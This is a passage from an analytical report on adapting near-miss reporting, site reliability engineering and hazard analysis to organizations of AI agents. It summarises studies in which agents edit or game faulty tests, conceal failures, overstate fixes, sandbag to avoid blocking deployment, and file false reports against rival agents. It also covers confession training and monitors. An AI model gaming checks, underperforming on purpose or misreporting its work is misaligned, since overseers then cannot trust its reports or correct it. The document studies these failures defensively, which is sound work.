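Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI developers. Their proposal is for the people who build AI, who can lose their jobs for reporting a problem. Agents don't face that risk, so some of the protections matter less for them.

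### What carries over to agents

The payment service can log every command its agents run and every file they open, which gives it far more information than NASA gets from a pilot's recollection. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on routine database tasks that contained hidden hazards. In one task, agents guessed the names of administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials, and the databases refused every attempt. The researchers could count these events without the agents' help.

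The agents' own accounts were less complete. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it had already used up its turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Larger models may do better, but they still can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

Agents also leave problems they have noticed out of their reports. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. In 467 of 840 runs, the agent cheated by editing the test or by writing code to satisfy it. The agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of those runs, but explained it clearly in its final report in only 30%. Kimi K3 explained it in 84% of its cheating runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none. Two Claude models never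 cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs.

Ordinary failures can have the same effect. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple reading, writing and searching tasks where something didn't work, and found that agents concealed failures and claimed to have done things they hadn't. *DecepEval* (2026) describes a coding agent that understood a defect but, under pressure from an evaluation, overstated how much of it had been fixed.

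An agent can learn to hide faults without fearing punishment. If training scores an answer that hides a fault higher than the same answer with the fault admitted, the model learns to stay silent. For agents, the most useful part of aviation's reporting system is therefore the separation between whoever receives reports and whoever hands out penalties. Anonymity matters less, and removing an agent's name would only make its report harder to investigate.

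In the payment service, reports should go to the on-call engineer through a channel that the orchestrator can't filter. The software should also leave them out of the track record it uses to choose an expert in an emergency, since an agent that reports many near-misses may simply be more candid. The humans still need some protection, because a report may reveal that an engineer wrote a misleading instruction.

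### A definition that two people would apply alike

There appears to be no standard definition of a near-miss for AI agents. The nearest official term is "AI hazard," which the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, defines as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident." Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adopt this definition, but two people could easily disagree about what is plausible. The payment service could instead count an event as a near-miss if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

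- Did an agent attempt an action, or hand on work as finished, that broke a written limit or rested on a false belief?
- Would a harm on the builder's written list have followed if one safeguard or one lucky circumstance had been absent?
- Did that harm fail to occur?

Here are four events that qualify.

| Event | Harm that could have followed | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The storage agent tries to delete live charge records because it believes it is connected to the test database | Customers pay again when the service retries a charge | Its permissions |
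| A coding agent submits code that treats every missing confirmation as a failed charge | Customers pay twice | A test of the submitted code |
| The agent assigned to alerts also changes a retry setting | Customers pay twice | Luck: the service no longer uses that setting |
| A coding agent removes the limit on refunds, and the reviewer notices only because it opened the wrong file | The service refunds far too much money | Luck |

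The wording of the questions settles some borderline cases. An agent that finds a fault in its own draft and fixes it is doing ordinary work, because it hasn't handed the draft on yet. An agent that considers a forbidden deletion but doesn't try it hasn't had a near-miss. If a customer pays twice and gets a refund an hour later, harm has occurred, so the event is an incident.

The builder also needs a rule for counting near-misses. If the storage agent tries the same deletion fourteen times and three agents report it, that counts as one near-miss. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of agent failures, similarly merges multiple reports of an event into one record.

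To test the definition, two people can separately classify the same 100 events from the logs. Suppose they agree on 90, and each labels 20 as near-misses. They would agree on about 68 by chance (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

(0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The ten disagreements will show which harms or limits the builder needs to describe more precisely.

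### Rewards and penalties for reporting

If agents earn a point for every report, they have a reason to report trivia. The definition of a near-miss excludes much of this, but not staged near-misses. An agent could attempt a deletion that it expects the database to refuse, then collect a point for reporting the attempt. If the permissions are set wrongly, the deletion will succeed.

Penalizing agents for admitting near-misses encourages them to stay silent. Suppose an agent loses five points for admitting a near-miss and ten if someone discovers one it concealed. If 30% of concealed near-misses are discovered, an agent that conceals one loses three points on average, which is less than it would lose by admitting it. The builder could improve detection or increase the penalty for concealment, but it is simpler to remove the penalty for admission, as the FAA does for honest mistakes.

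Agents can also use reports to harm other agents. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, cites research in which badly behaved agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors. An accusation against another agent should therefore have no effect until someone has checked it against the logs.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes rewarding a model's honesty about its answer separately from the answer itself. After answering, the model is prompted for a second output, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats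 can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in a third of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 13% of its violations.

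In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both outputs. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted them. The confessions became more accurate as training went on, even though the same judge scored them.

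*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happened because an honest confession is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so cheating is more likely to earn the task reward. Even if the model could also fool the confession judge half the time, it would do better to confess as long as that judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. The model can usually get its confession accepted by showing how it cheated.

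The argument is weaker for subtle faults. If a judge has a 1% chance of noticing a hidden fault but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down, the model may score better by confessing something minor and omitting the serious fault. OpenAI also acknowledges that confessions reveal misbehavior without preventing it.

In follow-up tests, Barak and colleagues found that models that had misbehaved were more likely to admit it clearly after confession training. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which models deliberately gave wrong answers because a high score would have stopped their deployment. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why. Confessions were often less useful to a monitor than the model's written reasoning, although some of the tests suited confessions poorly. The researchers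 also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

Confession training should help more with deliberate shortcuts than with honest mistakes, because almost all of OpenAI's missed confessions came from models that were confused or hadn't realized they had made an error. The storage agent in the payment service would have the same problem, since it thinks it is connected to the test database.

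*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another approach, which puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights. These weights are inactive while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't make the model worse at that work.

### Reporting without retraining

A builder who rents a model can't use these training methods but can change the model's tools and instructions. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty automatic checkers. Some agents had a tool for reporting defects, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

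| What the agent had | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | not available |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | not available |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real defect. Agents solved about as many problems with the tool and policy as without them. Agents could also mention a defect in their final answers, but they seldom did. Across all the runs, including another group given only a short instruction not to cheat, a monitor found concerns in the agents' reasoning or code comments 44.3% of the time, but only 11.8% of final answers mentioned one.

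The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the prompts that offered it also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. Instructions alone can have a large effect. When Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome, no agent cheated in any of the 280 runs.

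Both experiments gave agents an acceptable way to leave a problem unsolved. The payment service could do the same by letting an agent close a task as "unfinished, problem reported" without losing credit. But these results concern defects in the task, and an agent may be less willing to report its own mistakes.

### Estimating what both sources miss

Suppose that in one month software finds 60 near-misses in the payment service's logs, agents report 40, and 24 events appear in both sets. (These numbers are illustrative.) The software found 24 of the 40 events that agents reported, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all near-misses, about 100 must have occurred. In general, the estimated total is

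*N* = *L* × *R*/*B*,

where *L* is the number found in the logs, *R* the number that agents reported and *B* the number in both. The two sources together found 76 different events (60 + 40 − 24), so both missed about 24. With counts this small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 120.

The estimate assumes that the sources are independent, so that an event in the logs is no more likely than any other to appear in an agent's report. In practice, both sources tend to catch the obvious events. A refused deletion produces an error message that the software can log and the agent can see, but a wrong assumption that happens to do no harm may appear in neither source. If 50 events missing from both sources also occurred, the formula would still give 100 when the true total was 150.

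The estimate is also too low if agents see the software's alerts before writing their reports. If this raised the overlap from 24 to 36, the formula would give 67. If the builder instead told agents to report only what the software couldn't detect, and the overlap fell to 12, the formula would give 200, which is too high. Failing to recognize that two records describe the same event also makes the estimate too high.

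Gomez's results allow a rough check of the formula, because all 720 runs with the reporting tool involved a known defect. The monitor identified the defect in 275 runs and the agents' reports identified it in 153. At least one of the two identified it in 348 runs, so both did in 80. The formula therefore gives an estimate of 275 × 153/80, or about 526 runs with a defect, which is 27% below the true 720. Some defects didn't appear in any material the agents could read, which made them hard for both sources to find.

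A builder can get a more independent estimate by having the engineer read the complete logs of a random 5% of tasks. If she finds eight near-misses, the total is probably around 160, but could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 315. Planted faults also help, because the builder knows how many there are.

### From a report to a change

When the storage agent tries to delete the live records, software can log and flag the refused command. Before the task ends, the software should also ask the agent which limits applied, whether it kept to them and what it assumed without checking. It should reserve a turn for the answer, because Kaya and colleagues found that agents often ran out of turns before reporting. The software then combines the flag and the agent's answer into one record.

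The record should contain enough information to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that records of security incidents should also cover what agents read from and wrote to memory, how they delegated work and what they said to one another.

The engineer can't investigate every near-miss equally. She could start with those where only luck prevented serious harm, then turn to those that recur. The blocked deletion is less urgent because a safeguard worked, but a second attempt by another agent would suggest that the cause is still there.

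Ezell and colleagues divide causes into system factors, such as the agent's training and instructions; contextual factors, such as its tools and information; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The storage agent made a cognitive error when it misjudged which database it was using. But the live and test databases had the same name, and the role specification didn't tell the agent to check the address. The engineer may have chosen that name herself, which is one reason to use a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes rather than someone to blame.

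Giving the databases different names would help every agent, but telling the storage agent to be more careful would help little. NASA spreads lessons through a monthly newsletter, but an agent that starts each task afresh won't remember a newsletter, so the lesson has to go into the code, the permissions, the role specification or a test.

The engineer then has to check whether the change worked. Suppose agents attempted such deletions 12 times in 3,000 tasks before she renamed the databases and 4 times in the next 3,000. If renaming had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise about 8% of the time, so the evidence that it helped is suggestive but not strong.

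She can learn more by recreating the original task in a test system. If the agent attempts the wrong deletion in 15 of 50 runs with the old names and in none of 50 with the new ones, the true rate with the new names is probably below about 6%. She should repeat the test after every model upgrade, because a new model might make the same mistake for a different reason.

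## Borrowing daily routines from site reliability engineering

Google developed site reliability engineering to run large software services with explicit reliability targets. Site reliability engineers routinely make a change and then measure whether it worked. They look after automated systems that can fail in seconds, so a builder of agent organizations can borrow most of their routines with few adjustments. The error budget, the amount of failure a target permits, needs the most care. It suits frequent, repairable failures but not the loss of customers' records. For losses like that, Google has turned to hazard analysis to find dangerous conditions before they cause harm.

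### Where the routines match the five principles

Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* draws on interviews with a dozen employees who had worked in fields such as nuclear submarines, air traffic control and lifeguarding. Many of those fields also ran drills and reviewed their incidents, but they differed on automation. On one Navy submarine, operating a valve took an operator, a supervisor and a crew member on the phone to the watch officer. The Navy worried that a computer could make a large, irreparable mistake too quickly. Britain's civil nuclear industry has a rule of thumb that a plant must automate any response it needs within 30 minutes.

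A builder can use both rules. Software should halt duplicate charges in the payment service, because the on-call engineer may take ten minutes to answer. Permanently deleting old records can wait for several people to agree.

The interviews are recollections, so they don't show that the shared practices prevent accidents. The routines also match high-reliability organizing only loosely in places.

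| Principle | Closest routine | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | A written review after each significant incident | An error budget tolerates small failures that high-reliability organizing would examine |
| Reluctance to simplify | Senior engineers check that the review went deep enough | A reliability target reduces the whole service to a few numbers |
| Sensitivity to operations | Live measurements of the service | They cover only what somebody chose to measure |
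| Commitment to resilience | Undoing bad releases and rehearsing failures | A close match, but people mostly rehearse failures they can imagine |
| Deference to expertise | Temporary roles during an incident | A commander hands out the roles and may not pick the best-informed person |

### Setting a target

A service level indicator is a carefully defined measure of how well a service is working, such as the share of card charges that go through. A service level objective is the target for that indicator, such as 99.9% over a month. Google's *Service Level Objectives* advises engineers to start from what users care about and to set as few objectives as they can. Engineers then measure the indicator, compare it with the objective, and, if it falls short, work out a fix and carry it out.

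The chapter also warns against basing the target on current performance, because doing so may commit a team to a level that takes heroic effort to maintain. Doing much better than the target causes trouble too. Chubby, one of Google's infrastructure services, was so dependable that its users came to expect more than Google had promised, so Google began taking it offline on purpose.

Agents make it harder to choose an indicator because they can complete an action incorrectly without producing an error message. For example, an agent can label a fraud report as a billing question even when every server is working properly. An organization of agents has to make somebody responsible for correctness, which Google treats as an important sign of health but usually not as the reliability engineers' responsibility.

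### Working an error budget

A target of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime over 30 days, according to Google's *Availability Table*. Counting failed requests is more useful than measuring downtime for a service that is rarely down everywhere at once. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day and can fail 250 of them while still meeting a 99.99% target.

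The budget works as a procedure:

1. Product managers set the objective for the quarter.
2. The monitoring system, as a neutral party, measures actual performance.
3. Engineers may release new versions as long as some of the budget remains.
4. If failures use up the budget, releases stop while the team works on testing and repairs.

A gentler version slows releases when the budget is nearly gone. Failures the team didn't cause, such as a network outage, also count against the budget.

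Google introduced the budget to settle a conflict of incentives. It judged developers mainly on how fast they released features, and reliability engineers on how stable the service was. With a shared budget, developers who are close to the limit ask for more testing themselves because they don't want to lose their next launch. Google says this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

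If the payment service's orchestrator is scored on finished requests, it has the same incentive as the developers but no reason to save any of the error budget. The deployment tool should therefore read the remaining budget directly from the monitoring system and refuse risky releases once it is gone. The tool needs an exception for repairs, or it would block the release that fixes the problem. Google lets teams loosen an objective that slows them down too much, but in an agent organization only a human should be able to loosen one.

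### Separate budgets for different harms

Suppose an agent organization takes 200,000 actions a month and aims for 99.9% of them to succeed, which allows 200 failures. (These numbers, and those for the payment service below, are illustrative.) The organization would meet this target whether it mislabeled 200 customer requests, which someone could correct in a day, or permanently deleted 200 customer records, which would be a disaster.

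A single total can also hide where the failures occur. If 2,000 of the actions are refunds and all 200 failures are among them, one refund in ten fails.

Google gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. Engineers would want to fix missing profile pictures quickly, but if the app showed one user's private contacts to another, they should take the whole service down until they found the cause.

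A builder can derive separate budgets by deciding how much of each kind of harm the organization will accept in a month and dividing that amount by the harm from one failure. Harm is measured here by repair time.

| Kind of action | Actions a month | Repair time per failure | Repair time accepted | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling requests | 180,000 | 2 minutes | 6 hours | 180 (0.1%) |
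| Changing settings that someone can restore | 19,900 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10 (about 0.05%) |
| Permanently deleting records | 100 | No repair possible | None | 0 |

Repair time doesn't include lost sales or customer annoyance, so a real calculation might use money instead. Based on the table, keeping deleted records in an archive for 30 days may be a better remedy than a strict target, because a wrong deletion would take only an hour to repair if someone noticed it within that time.

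### Where budgets stop working

An error budget works only when failures happen often enough to measure. At 100 permanent deletions a month, a builder would need about 25 years without a failure, or 30,000 deletions, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 goes wrong. A budget of zero also gives no warning, because the first failure it records is already a loss. The builder should instead count conditions that come before a loss, such as requests to delete records that have no tested backup.

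Budgets also work only if someone can count the failures. Suppose the engineer checks 1,000 of the month's 180,000 labels and finds one mistake. The true total could be anywhere from about 5 to 1,000, so she can't tell whether the organization has kept to its budget of 180. Even if she checked 20,000 labels and found 20 mistakes, the range would be about 110 to 280, and she still couldn't tell.

Agents can also use up a budget too fast for a monthly or even daily check to help. If 50 agents together take 25 actions a second and a shared fault makes every action fail, they reach 200 failures in eight seconds. The software therefore has to track how fast failures accumulate. It might pause a type of action when failures use up a tenth of its monthly budget within an hour, which is 72 times the rate that would make the budget last the month.

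### Releasing changes in stages

Google calls the first, small stage of a staged release "canarying". Engineers have to choose how large to make that stage and how long to wait.

A small first stage limits the damage from an obvious fault. Suppose the payment service handles 1,200 charges an hour and a faulty release charges every customer twice. If someone undoes the release after ten minutes, a full release will have affected 200 customers and a 1% release two.

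Rare faults take more traffic to detect. If the new version double-charges three in every 1,000 customers, it has to process about 1,000 charges for a 95% chance of producing at least one duplicate. That takes 83 hours at 1% of traffic but only a little over 8 hours at 10%. The builder could run the first stage at 1% for an hour and the second at 10% for at least 8 hours.

That schedule stops working when agents write code quickly. At 40 changes a day, about 14 would be in the second stage at once, and there isn't enough traffic to give each its own tenth. The service could reserve the long stage for the six changes a day that affect timing, stored records or alerts, so that only about two would be in it at a time. In *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's own plans, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect the same bottleneck as AI multiplies the number of changes. They call for automated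 checks of the system's health to set the pace of each release.

They also explain why undoing a release becomes riskier. If dozens of other changes have followed the faulty one, going back to the last good version may also remove a security fix. Engineers can avoid this by giving each new feature a switch that turns off only that feature. Knight Capital's losses began when the company reused an old switch like this, so someone has to remove switches the service no longer needs.

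A new model or role specification should be rolled out in stages too, because it can change the agents' behavior as much as new code can. The builder could send 1% of tasks to a team whose agents all run the new model. Changing one agent at a time would test a mixture of old and new models that the organization doesn't intend to keep.

### Roles during an incident

Google's *Managing Incidents* describes roles that resemble those of incident command. A commander keeps track of the overall situation and holds every role not assigned to someone else, an operations lead works on the fault, and a third person keeps others informed. Only the operations team may change the system. Google's *Incident Response* adds that responders should keep a working record and declare incidents early and often.

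Among agents, software can enforce the limit on who changes the system. In the earlier incident with incompatible charge records, the storage agent would lead operations, and the on-call engineer would take command once she answered. A separate agent could answer questions from the working record, so that status requests wouldn't fill the storage agent's context window during the repair.

### Postmortems when a model is the cause

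Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding in advance which events require a postmortem, a written review of an incident. Common triggers are any data loss, an on-call engineer having to step in, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it as widely as is useful.

In Google's blameless postmortems, the writers assume that everyone acted with good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. The chapter argues that "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes". When one engineer's release took down a critical service for four minutes, he undid it immediately, and colleagues at Google gave him two bonuses and applause.

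That argument is weaker for a model, since its developer can retrain it. A reviewer also can't assume good intentions, because agents sometimes cheat on a task and leave the cheating out of their reports. For agents, "blameless" could instead mean that the review treats the model as one possible cause and tests it like any other.

To do that, the builder can repeat the earlier test of old and new database names and add a third condition in which a different model does the task. The table shows two patterns that 50 repeats of each condition might produce, for a hypothetical case in which the storage agent's mistaken deletion of live records succeeded.

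| Conditions | Wrong deletions if the names were the cause | Wrong deletions if the model was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same names | 20 | 20 |
| Same model, clearer names | 0 | 18 |
| Another model, same names | 19 | 1 |

The first pattern is a reason to rename the databases, and the second to retrain or replace the model. Real results will often fall between the two. Even with the second pattern, retraining shouldn't be the only fix, because it can change the model's behavior on other tasks. Removing the permission to delete live records would protect customers whichever model the agent runs on.

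### Planned failure exercises

Google's engineers deliberately cause failures to test whether systems and people respond as expected. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* traces this program of disaster recovery tests to 2006. The nuclear Navy drilled far more often. A former submarine engineer recalled that crews broke real equipment, within set limits, two or three days a week. Aviation relies on simulators because a live test could endanger passengers.

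The exercises carry some risk. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that caused a real outage despite thorough review, because engineers had misunderstood how several systems depended on one another. The team also failed to follow an incident procedure that Google had introduced only a few weeks earlier.

For the payment service, an exercise might switch off the reviewer just before a release. Beforehand, the engineer writes down that the deployment tool should refuse the release and alert her within a minute. She also sets a limit on the damage and decides how to end the exercise. She runs the exercise on a copy of the service first, then on the live service with a harmless change, and investigates any difference from what she wrote down.

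Backup agents need such tests most, because teams never use them in ordinary work. AWS's guide *Multi-agent orchestration* lists untested backups as a common problem that teams discover only during real incidents. For example, a backup deployment agent might lack permission to undo a release.

The Navy repeats its drills so that crews don't forget what to do. An agent that starts every task afresh won't improve with practice, so an exercise tests its instructions, tools and stored notes instead. Practice still helps the on-call engineer, who may need it more as agents take over the easy incidents.

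### Google's turn to hazard analysis

In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) argue that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that Google's products now face failures that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and data loss. For these they want "error budgets of zero". They also point out that learning from past failures doesn't necessarily help to anticipate one that has never occurred.

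They adopted a method from Leveson, the systems-safety engineer who criticized high-reliability theory for confusing reliability with safety. Her approach treats an accident as a failure to control how the parts of a system interact, even if every part works as designed. In the forward-looking version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst lists the actions each controller can take and asks how each one could be unsafe. An action can be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to the storage agent's job of deleting old charge records.

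| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Old records fill the database and charges stop |
| The action itself is wrong | The agent deletes records of charges that the bank hasn't confirmed |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a record before the last retry, so the customer pays twice |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps deleting after it has removed the old records |

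The third row is the double charge caused by the three coding agents' changes. An analyst could find this problem before anyone had made those changes. It leads to the same requirement as before, that records must outlast the longest retry. The analyst then looks for ways the system could violate that requirement, including false information that would lead a well-behaved agent to do so.

False information caused a significant outage at Google in 2021. An automated program reduced the computing resources reserved for services that weren't using their full share. For one critical service, it received a usage figure that was far too low and, working as designed, calculated a reduction that would leave the service short. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone that a reduction was pending. When the delay ended, the reduction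 took effect and caused the outage.

The program was ordinary automation, but an AI agent that trusted the same figure could have made the same mistake. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call such a period a hazard state, in which nothing has gone wrong yet but bad conditions could lead to a loss. A count of large pending reductions that no human had seen would have revealed the hazard during those weeks, while an error budget would have shown nothing unusual.

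They report that STPA found hundreds of dangerous scenarios in Google's systems, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. They don't report how many of those scenarios would have led to outages, or compare the systems they analyzed with others. They analyzed the outage they describe in detail after it had happened, when a flaw is easier to see.

Google has continued to use STPA. Its engineers gave conference talks about the method in 2025, and the company has published an analysis of a Google Maps incident, using the version of STPA designed for looking back at accidents. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on safety engineering, which opens with a day in 2019 when people mostly couldn't find places in Japan on Google Maps.

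STPA is harder to apply to agents than to a program that does one thing. An analyst can list everything the resource-cutting program can do, but can't do the same for an agent that can run any command. Giving agents a small set of tools makes the analysis possible and also limits the damage they can do.

### Agents that do the operations work

Google also uses AI agents to respond to incidents in its own services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from humans doing everything to agents handling an entire incident. At level 1, AI investigates and humans act. At level 2, an agent can make a change after a human approves it. At level 3, it can act alone in certain well-defined cases. An agent called AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents.

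The best evidence of a benefit is for level 1. In a randomized comparison, engineers who received an AI-generated hypothesis about an incident's cause took 10% less time on average to stop its effects. Google credits another tool, which assembles the relevant data on one screen, with reducing this time by roughly 44% in the incidents it supports. The paper doesn't explain how Google made that comparison, and the supported incidents may be easier than the rest.

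A 10% reduction shortens a one-hour outage to 54 minutes, which still exceeds a downtime budget of 43.2 minutes a month. A 44% reduction shortens it to about 34 minutes, leaving about 9 minutes of the budget for the rest of the month.

AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often its diagnoses or repairs were right. In their test, a proposed repair counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version to change. They also describe a case where the agent misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem.

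Every change AI Operator requests to Google's systems must go through separate software that predicts its effect, checks for conflicts with other changes and limits how fast agents can act. If the risk looks unusually high, the software sends the request to a human, even if the agent could normally act alone. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every change the agents are making. The payment service could copy this arrangement on a smaller scale, starting with a trial run of each repair to show which records it would alter.

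When AI Operator can't find the cause, it hands the incident to a human along with the history of its investigation. The builder should have software assemble that history from the logs, in case the agent stops before it can report.

The handover also depends on the human being able to take over. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that trying to preserve manual skills is counterproductive as agents take on routine incidents, and that engineers should focus on designing safeguards. But their system sends people the incidents it can't solve, so they will face the hardest cases with less recent practice. A builder could have the on-call engineer handle one routine incident a week while the agent only monitors, and compare how long she takes from month to month.

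## Testing whether an agent organization has become more reliable

An assessor can test the effect of one practice by running the same agent organization hundreds of times with and without it and comparing the results. No one could do this with an aircraft carrier, for example by repeating a deployment without the chief petty officers to see whether more aircraft were lost. These experiments can show whether a practice reduces common failures, but not whether it makes a very rare accident rarer. They can also mislead if agents recognize a test and behave differently in it.

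### Setting up the comparison

The assessor first writes down which harms she will count. For the payment service, these might be duplicate charges, lost payment records and releases that nobody can undo. If she chose them after seeing the results, she could pick whichever had decreased.

The builder then needs two baselines: the team as it stands, and the best single agent with the same tools and computing budget. The second baseline matters because teams often do worse than one agent. Pappu and colleagues' teams did worse than their best member, and the organizations in the Anthropic study did worse than a single agent on ethics. If a practice only brings the team up to the level of a single agent, the builder could get the same result by using that agent alone.

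Next, she inserts anomalies into a copy of the service, such as a lost bank confirmation, an outdated entry in the shared state record, or a report of tests that never ran. She should also do a similar number of runs with no anomaly, so that she can count false alarms.

Finally, she removes one practice at a time and keeps everything else the same, including the total computing budget. If removing a second checker frees a tenth of the computing, the remaining agents should get that tenth. Otherwise the experiment may measure the effect of more computing rather than the effect of the checker.

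Two practices can guard against the same fault. Suppose the reviewer tests all recent changes together, and a program separately checks that records outlast the longest retry. Either would catch the double charge, so removing just one changes nothing. If an assessor removed each one separately, concluded that both were useless, and dropped both, the fault would get through. She should therefore also test removing such practices in pairs.

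### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Planted anomalies that an agent reports | Accepting a warning that names no fault |
| Time to stop | Dangerous operations halted within ten minutes | Averaging only the runs where somebody stopped |
| Harm done | Each listed harm separately, with the worst run | Reporting only an average |
| False alarms | Releases held in runs with no planted anomaly | Ignoring real faults that nobody planted |
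| Cost | Computing, delay and the engineer's time | Leaving out the engineer |

The average time to stop a fault is especially misleading. Suppose that without a practice, agents stop 50 of 100 faults after two minutes each. With the practice, they stop the same 50 just as fast and another 40 after eight minutes each. The average rises from 2 minutes to 4.7, although the organization has clearly improved.

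*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve more measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over that period. They tested only single agents, but an assessor can apply most of the measures to a group.

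Their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, and one that solves every task half the time scores 0. (With only five runs per task, that second agent would average about 0.2 by chance.) A reviewer that misses the same fault in every run also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the detection rate.

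Robustness is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the ordinary success rate. Most models were robust to tool errors, but their robustness to reworded instructions varied widely. An assessor should therefore test a few rewordings of each role specification, in case a practice works only with one phrasing.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score has a milder version of the same problem, since it is based on the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. An organization that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Reporting each harm separately is safer.

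The answer key needs checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one of the two benchmarks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. A second person should confirm that each planted anomaly leads to the harm on the list.

### How many runs it takes

A small difference between two sets of runs may be noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, repeating the same 500 tasks ten times in each configuration. Scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repeats. Setting the models' sampling randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. A three-point improvement between one test before a change and one test after is therefore weak evidence that the change helped.

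The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. To compare a miss rate of *p* with a miss rate of *q*, each arm of the experiment needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*p* − *q*)²

independent runs. To show that a practice cuts missed anomalies from 20% to 10%, the assessor needs 7.85 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200 runs per arm. To show a fall from 1% to 0.5%, she needs about 4,700. Both are cuts of one half, but the gap in the rarer case is twenty times smaller, and the formula squares it.

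For measures such as cost, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses a simpler rule of 16 × sd²/gap² runs per arm, where sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the difference to be detected. If the standard deviation of cost is $6, detecting a $2 difference takes 144 runs per arm.

Testing five useless practices at the 5% level gives a 23% chance that at least one will appear to matter. Using a 1% level for each test brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but raises the number of runs needed per configuration from 200 to about 290. Testing the full team, the single agent and five versions of the team, each with one practice removed, therefore takes about 2,000 runs, plus the runs without anomalies.

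### Why new scenarios count for more than repeats

These figures assume that all runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not, because they share its difficulty. If an agent misses a lost confirmation once, it will probably miss it again.

The formula for the effective number of voters also gives the effective number of runs. Suppose the assessor runs 20 scenarios ten times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. Each set of ten is equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent runs, so her 200 runs are equivalent to about 54 independent runs.

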